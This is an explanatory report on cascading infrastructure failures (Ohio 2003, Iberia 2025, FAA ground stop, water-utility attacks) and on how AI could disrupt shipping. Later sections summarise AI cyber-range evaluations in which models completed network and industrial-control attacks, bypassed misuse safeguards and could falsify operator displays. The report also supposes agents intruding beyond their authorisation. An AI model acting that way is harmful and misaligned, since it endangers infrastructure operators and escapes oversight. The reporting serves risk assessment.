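A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. The main immediate reserve is the energy of motion in the spinning generators. If demand exceeds supply, they slow down, and the frequency of the current falls with them:

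df/dt = −f₀·ΔP / (2H)

Here f is the frequency, f₀ is its normal value (50 hertz in Europe), and ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the running generators' capacity. H is how long the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that full capacity, typically a few seconds. If H is 4 seconds and the shortfall is 10 per cent, the frequency falls by about 0.6 hertz per second. It would reach 49 hertz, where European grids start disconnecting customers automatically, in 1.6 seconds if no other power station increased its output.

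No operator can diagnose a fault in that time, so engineers leave the first response to relays, devices that disconnect a line or generator when a measurement crosses a limit. But each disconnection pushes power onto other lines or changes the voltage nearby, which may trip another relay, so a small fault can grow into a large one without any human action.

Failures rarely spread as quickly in ports as they do on a power grid. When a port that normally serves eight ships a day shuts down, one more ship joins the queue about every three hours, and one stopped crane does not make the next one stop. Staff can spend an hour diagnosing the fault without making the eventual damage much worse. A ship in a channel is more like the grid, because its crew may have only minutes to respond. The Dali hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes after it first lost power.

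### Two hours in Ohio

The largest blackout in North American history cut power to up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario on 14 August 2003, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees, but the control-room alarm had failed, so the operators did not know about the outages and took no action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

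The alarm failed because of a flaw in a program compiled from four million lines of code, as The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains. FirstEnergy's spokesman said in Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* that the flaw had never surfaced before that day and took weeks to find. The operators relied on the alarm to tell them about changes, and a failed alarm looks much like one that has not been triggered.

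The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) states that the alarms stopped at about 2.14 p.m. Another line, Sammis-Star, disconnected just before 4.06 p.m. Its loss closed a main path into northern Ohio and triggered the cascade, according to EEPower. The cascade was over by about 4.13 p.m. For nearly two hours before it began, the operators could have reduced the load on the remaining lines, for instance by cutting off some customers. Once it began, they had seven minutes, too little even for operators who knew what was happening.

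NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects root-cause explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". The task force likewise put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communication, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. This is fair, because a utility should be able to find out that its alarm has failed. The software still mattered, because without the alarm, people lost hours in which they could have helped.

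### Thirty-two seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power because the voltage rose too high. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout.

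Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends largely on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it. When a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and relays may then disconnect other generators to protect them. Less reactive power is then absorbed, and the voltage rises further.

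The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), except the last, which comes from the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
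| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls; the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

The first three losses add up to 2,010 megawatts, about 8 per cent of the power Spain was using. Digital Substation says the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, apparently because it counts from smaller disconnections earlier in the same minute.

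Spanish operators had to connect the shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. They had disconnected some that morning, when swings in the power flow pushed the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The automatic defences also failed. Spain and Portugal both had systems that disconnect customers when the frequency drops. This is the right remedy for a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise a voltage that is already too high.

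The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltage that would trip the relays. Many solar and wind plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, some because relays acted instantly on a voltage measured in the wrong place. Large numbers of solar panels too small for the grid companies to monitor also switched off automatically.

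The findings do not support blaming solar or wind power as such, as the grid specialist Nicholas Etherden pointed out after publication. They also do not determine legal responsibility, which is a matter for the national authorities. Like the Dali's automatic engine shutdown, the relays protected individual machines but harmed the system as a whole.

People can do a lot before such a cascade, by setting the relays correctly and keeping the voltage well below the limit. They can do almost nothing during the cascade. Afterwards they can restore the supply, which took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A faster automatic controller might have connected the reactors in time, but nobody could have checked its decision before it took effect. Nobody will be able to check the decisions of an AI system that controls a grid at this speed either, so people would have to approve its limits in advance.

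### Aircraft can stop, but only on the ground

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 3.30 p.m. to 8.15 p.m. Communications and radar data had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct long-distance flights. It was the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

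Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers and pilots brought them down safely using the radios and radar feeds that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Stopping departures helped because each landing then reduced the number of aircraft controllers had to handle. The stop also disrupted passengers' travel. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the stop did not cause all of them.

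FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary analysis of the cause on 1 December. According to that analysis, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried in October to install a new router, a device that directs network traffic, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He failed and returned on 13 November. A fault in the fibre-optic line, which he did not know about, kept the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. The FAA counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

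L3Harris describes the problem as an incompatibility between two types of router. The maker of the new device says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, concluded that L3Harris had put devices with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they belonged at its centre. All three agree that a flood of messages overloaded the equipment, and they differ mainly over who was at fault. The transport secretary has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

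Cisco also concluded that L3Harris prolonged the instability by being slow to detect it. An FAA employee helped trace the source hours after the trouble began. An FAA report on a similar outage in 2009 found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed, as the alarm had in Ohio.

### Water tanks buy time

A water utility stores treated water in tanks, so taps keep running for a while after the pumps stop. If a town uses 4,000 cubic metres a day and has 2,000 in its tanks, the supply lasts about 12 hours, or less if there is a large fire or a burst main. During that time, staff can open valves and start pumps by hand if there are enough of them to visit every site.

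In late July 2026, intruders attacked water utilities in several US states through programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They changed passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some ran their systems by hand for a sustained period, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. The federal agency CISA counted over 100 US water systems targeted that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many were disrupted.

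Minnesota had more than 30 of the attacked systems. One treatment plant there went offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), and state officials said drinking water stayed safe. Other utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and the water may be unsafe even after the pumps restart.

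The attackers got in through controllers that were reachable from the internet, some of which apparently still had the manufacturer's default password. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reports that two groups linked to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, but that the FBI had not named a culprit and investigators were considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

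Operators may not notice that they have lost control if attackers falsify their readings instead of locking them out. A federal advisory that Mondaq cites describes attackers who altered the readings on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. A tank is little help in that case, because staff may spend the 12 hours it provides believing that the pumps are running.

### One component at many sites

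The utilities had separate pipes, pumps and staff, but the attackers could use the same method on all of them because they targeted one manufacturer's controllers. A supplier can cause the same kind of failure by accident. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, the update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20. The program ran deep in the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

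CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download a correction, and staff had to go to each one and delete the faulty file.

Sending the update to 1 per cent of those computers first would have limited the initial damage to about 85,000. A gradual rollout works less well when the sites share a network. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers to the new type, and L3Harris had told lawmakers that only 69, about 2 per cent, were operational. One bad installation still disrupted 17 control centres because its messages could reach all of them. Engineers need barriers inside the network as well as a gradual rollout to contain that kind of fault.

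Nagoya's terminals shared a single system, but unconnected terminals could also stop together if they installed the same faulty update from a supplier on the same day.

### Ten seconds without power at Los Angeles

Failures also pass from one sector to another. One morning in August 2024, a dip in the electricity supply stopped major operations at the Port of Los Angeles, though it was so short that the city utility's monitors barely registered it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The power keeps going out at the Port of Los Angeles*. Restarting the port's computers and cranes can take several hours, partly because workers sometimes have to climb to the top of a 200-foot crane. By the time everything was running again, the unloading schedule was in disarray and dozens of trucks had backed up onto the freeway.

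This was the port's twelfth power-related outage of the year. In July a surge caused a driverless truck to crash into a container, so the vehicles do not always fail safely when their power is disturbed. The port's director, Gene Seroka, said an outage tends to affect only some terminals, which are usually running again within a couple of hours.

The time lost depends much more on the number of interruptions than on their length:

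lost time = N · (t(outage) + t(restart))

If each of the twelve outages had lasted ten seconds and each restart had taken two hours, an affected terminal would have lost power for a total of two minutes and been out of operation for 24 hours. A utility that judges its service by minutes of lost supply would count only the two minutes.

The utility attributed two of the outages to birds, one to a truck explosion and one to a bad transformer. It found no cause for five others that lasted ten seconds each. One of its managers said such brief interruptions usually start on the customer's side, and that customers were installing equipment sensitive to small changes in voltage. Terminal operators thought the utility was causing the interruptions. Monitoring equipment on both sides could have shown who was right, but nobody had installed it. At neighboring Long Beach, where another company supplies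 the power through mostly underground lines, the head of engineering could not recall any outages that year. This is some evidence that the Los Angeles supply was at fault, though it does not rule out sensitive equipment as the cause.

Batteries could probably carry a terminal's computers through a ten-second dip at modest cost. Cranes draw far more power and are harder to protect. The port is also replacing diesel machines with electric ones and expects to need almost twice as much power by the end of the decade, so a power cut will stop more of its work.

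### How quickly a failure crosses over

The Iberian blackout stranded people on trains across Spain and Portugal, as The Sun Malaysia reports, because electric railways have no reserve power of their own. By contrast, a port stoppage usually takes days or weeks to affect power stations that burn imported coal or oil, because they keep fuel on site. These reserves largely determine how much time people have before a failure in one sector causes a failure in another.

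Air traffic control depends just as directly on telecommunications. In 2025, two Dallas airports stopped flights for about five hours after failures in a data service. American Airlines' chief operating officer said the FAA had told the airline that two cut cables had disabled both the primary and secondary data paths, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA also said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

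Failures that happen close together in time may be unconnected. Around the time of the air traffic stop in November 2026, a software fault disrupted Chase's banking systems, and Microsoft's Outlook email was down for almost 24 hours. Hindustan Times describes the outages as unrelated, and Exame (2026) notes that nobody has linked them to cyberattacks.

A manual fallback can fail in the same blackout as the system it is meant to replace. Clerks who plan to take bookings by email need electricity and a working network, and so do the people emailing them. Corpus Christi's plan for its tankers would work better in a blackout, because two-way radios run on batteries and tugs could escort ships through parts of the channel.

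## How could AI disrupt shipping by mistake?

An AI system that its operator installed and authorised can disrupt shipping without an attacker if people or machines act on its bad forecast, plan or recommendation. This could happen when conditions differ from the system's training data, its objective omits an unwritten safety rule, its accuracy gradually declines, or many operators act on the same advice.

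No one has reported that AI caused any of the disruptions described so far, but an AI error may have disrupted a port or shipping lane without being identified. Few ports have let AI systems make decisions for long, and a poor berth plan would probably be recorded only as a late ship. For now, the reasons to expect such disruptions come mostly from experiments with AI agents, theory and events in other industries.

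### Conditions unlike the training data

Shinkyu Park, the engineer who discussed berth planning with Arab News, gave an example of how machine learning could help ports. On a Sunday, a model detects from AIS signals that a ship is sailing faster than usual. It predicts that the ship will arrive about ten hours early on Tuesday, when three ships will need the same berths. The planner then has two days to move one ship or ask another to slow down.

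The same chain can produce a bad plan. A model trained on normal years learns how long ships take from Asia to Rotterdam through Suez. If a war diverts them around the Cape of Good Hope, the voyage takes about 12 days longer. A model that relies on departure dates will reserve a berth, cranes and a shift of dockers for a ship that is still off Africa. A model that follows AIS positions will correct its forecast as the ship approaches, but near a war zone those positions may be false. In both cases the wrong forecast looks the same as a good one, and any software that uses it will rearrange the berths to match.

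The evidence for this mechanism is mostly general. Molloy (2025), in *The transformation of maritime operations*, warns that unpredictable AI behaviour could make shipping's systems brittle, with larger effects where many systems are connected, but gives no example from shipping. Operators can reduce the risk by checking whether each input falls within the range of the training data and ignoring the forecast if it doesn't. They can also message the ship's master for an estimated arrival time, which would immediately reveal a 12-day error.

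### A safety rule that nobody wrote down

Suppose an experienced planner never berths a passenger ferry beside a ship with hazardous cargo, but the rule is not in any database. The port installs software to reduce waiting time and gives it the length and depth of every berth. On a busy day, the only free berth is next to a ship with hazardous cargo. The software follows its incomplete instructions and assigns the ferry there. No automatic check flags the assignment, and the tug crews and dockers get their orders.

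A berth planner of this kind might look for the plan with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ wᵢ + λ·v

Here wᵢ is the waiting time of ship i in hours, v is the number of times the plan breaks the safety rule, and λ is the penalty for each breach, also in hours. If avoiding one breach would add 30 hours of waiting and λ is 20, the software breaks the rule. If nobody has written the rule down, λ is zero, and the software will break it to save a minute. If the rule is a fixed constraint instead, the software rejects every plan that breaks it, however much time the plan would save.

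Optimisation also makes this mistake more likely. Planners who know the rule leave the berth empty, so it looks like spare capacity in the port's data. A new employee might ask why nobody uses it, but an AI system optimising the schedule might assign a ship to it.

Park's warning about unwritten rules is an expert's judgement, and he doesn't cite an accident. He recommends turning such a rule into a fixed constraint, but somebody has to discover the rule first. Ports could find some of the missing rules by asking planners to give a reason whenever they overrule the software. Park also suggests that language models could turn staff's plain-language instructions into operational rules. Each new rule would still need testing against past plans, because a language model can misinterpret an instruction.

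### Gradual drift

A model can also become inaccurate as the port changes. Suppose a port's cranes slow by half a per cent a month as they age, while the berth planner still uses their original speed. A ship that used to take 24 hours to unload takes about seven minutes longer after the first month, which nobody is likely to notice. If the plan leaves two hours between ships, the gap absorbs the extra time for about 16 months. After that, each ship finishes too late for the next to start on time. By the end of the second year, unloading takes 27 hours, and if the berth is fully booked, each ship adds about an hour to the next one's delay.

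Anyone who compared every forecast with the actual result and averaged the errors would notice this problem within months. Weather and late cargo cause bigger errors every day, so it would be hidden in any single forecast.

An automated system's behaviour can also change overnight when its supplier replaces the underlying model. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 50 AI agents repeatedly chose between two roads that became slower as more agents used them. When given a daily tip naming the less crowded road, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini took an average of 64 minutes, while those using a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, at its default setting took 92. That setting makes Luna reason before answering, so the newer model may not be the only cause of the difference, but an operator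 who upgraded would have experienced both changes together. Testing a new model on past cases before switching would catch some of these changes, but Luna's problem appeared only when many copies used the roads together.

### Thirty ships and two ports

Suppose 30 ships approach two ports that can each serve ten ships a day. If the ships split evenly, each port gets 15, and the last ship is served after 1.5 days. If all 30 captains follow the same tool and it recommends one port to all of them, the last ship is served after three days while the other port stands idle. The average time until a ship is served also doubles, from about 0.75 days to 1.5.

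Each recommendation could be reasonable by itself, because the chosen port may have been slightly better for every ship. A single planner for all 30 ships would have split them between ports. The problem arises when the tool works out each customer's answer separately, without counting the ships it has already sent.

Old information can make the queue swing between the ports. Suppose 16 ships arrive each day, and the two ports could serve them without any queue by taking eight each. Every morning the tool sends all of that day's ships to the port that had the shorter queue a day earlier, or to port A if the queues were equal.

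| Day | Queues in the tool's figures (A, B) | Ships go to | Actual queues that evening (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 6, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | A | 12, 0 |
| 3 | 6, 0 | B | 2, 6 |
| 4 | 12, 0 | B | 0, 12 |
| 5 | 2, 6 | A | 6, 2 |
| 6 | 0, 12 | A | 12, 0 |

The pattern then repeats every four days. From the second day on, between 8 and 12 ships are waiting each evening. If the figures are up to date, the longest queue is 6 ships, because the tool still sends the whole day's ships to one port. If the figures are two days old, the longest queue is 24. Sailing time has a similar effect to old figures, since the queue may change before the ship arrives.

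The swing disappears if the tool counts the ships already on their way and divides new arrivals between the ports. Competing tools would need to share those counts.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Ezaki and colleagues observed a similar swing in their road experiment. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each round, the agents chose a road knowing their own recent travel times. The results below are for GPT-5.4 mini.

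| Daily message to the agents | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without any message, nearly all the agents changed roads every round. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road.

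The warning instead led about 96 per cent of the agents to stay on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. A single agent could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

Groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged about 62 minutes with either the travel times or the warning. Some people habitually followed the tip and others avoided it, so they spread out. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If shipping worked the same way, carriers that chose ports by hand would gain at the expense of those that used a common tool.

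The result depends heavily on the model. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini also moved away from the recommended road after the warning, but they did not get stuck, and their average travel times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes. The game is much simpler than choosing a port. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to avoid the recommended road.

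In a second experiment, described in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a road freight market in which 50 AI shippers chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, GPT, Claude and Gemini all chose the same carrier most often, and it received up to 76 per cent of the requests. It could not serve them all, so it turned loads away and raised its prices. Demand spread out within about a week, but shippers paid higher prices as part of the adjustment.

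Mixing the three suppliers' models had no clear effect on how concentrated the choices were, though five runs may have been too few to detect a modest one. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' average gain. Ports could similarly publish the number of free berths and update it with each booking. This should help more than asking operators to buy different AI products, although nobody has tested it in a port.

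### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so operators who all buy the best available model may get less variety than they expect.

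These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers compare. By that argument, the 33 per cent baseline may be too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models might agree on them. The figures also come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from port decisions.

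Correlation matters because it limits the benefit of having many separate tools. If n tools have errors with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 25 independent tools, the variance of the average is 4 per cent of a single tool's. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tools, it is 52 per cent, and adding more tools cannot bring it below 50 per cent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve economists, similarly argues that, in finance, agents built on one model share a risk that adding more agents does not reduce.

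Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is better than each person's own judgement and nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one candidate each from a ranked list. When both use the same algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same list, including any errors in it, whereas a separate ranking would give it a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

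In an invented example, two carriers each need one of three free berths, two good and one bad. A human planner ranks the bad berth first 10 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 60 per cent. The algorithm does better, at 6, 27 and 67 per cent. If both carriers use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so one of them gets the bad berth whenever the algorithm ranks that berth first or second, which happens 33 per cent of the time. If each uses its own human planner, the chance is 32.5 per cent. Yet each carrier does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if both had kept their planners.

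The loss in this example is tiny, and some researchers doubt that such losses are large in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan, the second of whom co-wrote the original theory, consider monoculture less problematic than its critics suppose. But they concede in a footnote that firms might crowd around the same candidates, causing searches to fail. Crowding is the main problem in shipping, because a ship sent to a good port still has to wait behind all the others sent there.

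### The 2010 flash crash as an analogy

On 6 May 2010, a leading index of American share prices fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that US regulators traced the trigger to a trader who used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The program's instructions left out price and time, much as the berth planner's left out the hazardous cargo. It sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, so heavier trading made it sell faster even when the price was falling.

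*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the US futures regulator, says the program was not the only cause. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and sellers were already having trouble finding buyers. The disruption spread to other markets within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices then stabilised, according to the regulators' findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

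Molloy cites the flash crash as a warning for shipping. The crash shows how an incomplete objective and many linked decisions can cause harm without an attack or a breakdown. Shipping errors develop more slowly, which gives people more time to catch them. A ship at 12 knots covers 288 nautical miles in a day, so planners may have hours or days to notice that too many ships are heading for one port. But an error is likely to be more expensive to correct once a ship has reached the wrong port, because the ship must either wait or sail to another, whereas traders can cancel an order in a second.

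The feedback also differs, because falling prices led to more selling, whereas a long queue normally discourages ships from joining it. This tends to stabilise a port, unless ships act on old information and overcorrect. In the simulation by Devetak and colleagues, every ship recalculated its route by the same rule, yet there was no runaway collapse, which is somewhat reassuring. Ships did sometimes bunch. During a closure of the Strait of Malacca, for example, arrivals at Singapore first fell, then rose temporarily when rerouted ships arrived together. But the ships did not choose their next port by the length of its queue, so the simulation does not test the two-port example.

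A power grid resembles a stock market more closely than shipping does, because both can fail before anyone has time to act. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents trading electricity move together and destabilise the market, but it does not claim that this has happened.

### The case for doubting it

There are good reasons to expect that most errors will stay small. Most AI in shipping only gives advice. Park's planner, for example, "still makes the call". Ports and carriers buy different products, which may fail in different ways, and a ship's master can refuse a dangerous order.

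The first of them is becoming weaker as automation makes more of the decisions. Qingdao's berth planner and the navigation system HiNAS Control, for example, already do more than advise. Ezaki and colleagues note that the first commercial AI agents to automate the choice of freight carriers were announced in 2026. Molloy reports that language models used ashore are beginning to affect ships' masters' freedom to decide. These examples show a trend, but not what share of shipping decisions AI now makes.

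Using different AI products offers partial protection. Claude and Gemini avoided the worst outcome in the road experiment, but in the freight market they favoured the same carrier as GPT. Products with different models may also share data, so two forecasting tools that use the same false AIS positions could both be wrong about the same ship.

A crew's power to refuse instructions works best against errors the crew can see. A master will refuse a berth that is too shallow, and a pilot may notice hazardous cargo alongside. But a master told to go to port A has no reason to refuse if it looks like a good choice, and cannot tell that 29 other ships have received the same advice. Someone who can see all the traffic would have to notice the problem. Even when an error is visible, people may trust the system too much to question it.

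The sceptics' case is strongest for container ships on regular services, because their ports of call are fixed in advance and carriers usually have contracts with particular terminals. Tankers and bulk carriers also go where their cargo is due. Many ships are likely to change destination at the same time only after a closure or a war, when information is out of date and conditions differ most from the AI's training data.

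## How could AI disrupt shipping by intrusion?

A person could use an AI model to break into a port's or ship's systems, or an AI agent could enter them without authorisation while working on another task. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly sorts AI risks by whether anyone intends the harm and whether a person or an AI acts. The difference matters for prevention because an AI company can turn away a customer who wants to attack a port, but an agent that exceeds its authorisation may be working on an ordinary request.

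Both kinds of intrusion have happened on IT networks, but there is no known case of AI using either to take control of a ship, a port or an industrial plant.

### From an office login to a moving machine

An intruder who wants to make a crane or a ship's engine malfunction has to complete the same four stages, whether the intruder is a person using an AI tool or an AI agent acting alone.

| Stage | What the intruder needs | What AI has done so far |
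|---|---|---|
| Entry to the office network | A way in from outside | Agents under test entered real organisations' systems |
| Movement to OT | A path from office computers to controllers | Models found one in a simulation and in a laboratory |
| Knowledge of the process | An understanding of what each machine does | Models worked out much of a laboratory plant |
| Effect despite safety functions | A harmful command that trips, limits and staff do not stop | A model moved a robotic arm in a laboratory, with human approval |

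The chance of a physical effect is the product of the chances of passing each stage:

P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

The probabilities p₁ to p₄ follow the order of the table, and each is the chance that an intruder who has reached that step will complete it. If each is 50 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, the intruder succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chances of entry, movement and knowledge to 90 per cent, the total rises to 36 per cent. But if safety functions and staff stop all but 2 per cent of harmful commands, the same increases raise the total only from 0.25 to about 1.5 per cent.

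An attack on a terminal's records can stop a port soon after the attacker gets in, while an attack on a ship's steering normally has to pass all four stages. NotPetya and the ransomware at Nagoya halted cargo just by making data unavailable.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can break into computer networks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent pursues a given goal by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company. It has four subnetworks and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

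Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

Another range, Cooling Tower, is closer to a port's machinery because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish it. Both got stuck on office computers before reaching the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so their failures are little evidence of their skill with industrial equipment. The newer Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. With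 so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI does not seem to have announced a newer result for Cooling Tower, although several stronger models have appeared since.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Cooling Tower also has no real machinery that could jam, trip or respond late.

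On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a research company. Its builders added many of the protections that a careful company would use and did not plant a route for the agent to find. They had spent five months on it and expected it to last much longer, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

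Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this network, since a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would manage it less than one time in 20. It is weaker evidence about real networks, because a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and no security staff were watching. AISI points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) that a real attacker would have to get in, get round the safeguards and avoid detection. Safeguards can be bypassed, though. AISI's testers got round GPT-5.5's in only six hours, and OpenAI then revised them.

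Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, so it shows little about ships' engines. It is more relevant to ports, where an intruder may be able to stop cargo by controlling only a terminal's office computers.

Defenders can use the same models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) found that AI attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the scenario, when the test network did not respond. The paper proposes adding AI defenders that monitor and repair the network during the attack. Tests with these defenders would better show how an attack might go at a port with good security staff, but not at a port with no security staff on duty at night.

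### Real machines in a laboratory

In October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy that sells security services, published results from tests of AI models on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with controllers, operators' screens, a motor and a robotic arm. The company gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents. The models achieved all eight goals the company had set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

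The models mostly used ordinary commands and weak passwords, as a skilled engineer could have. The main difference was speed. A single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. The models also recovered from mistakes. One changed the wrong copy of an operator's display, noticed that nothing had happened and found the right copy. It could then have sent commands to the controllers while showing operators false readings, as some attackers have already done to hide their actions on water systems.

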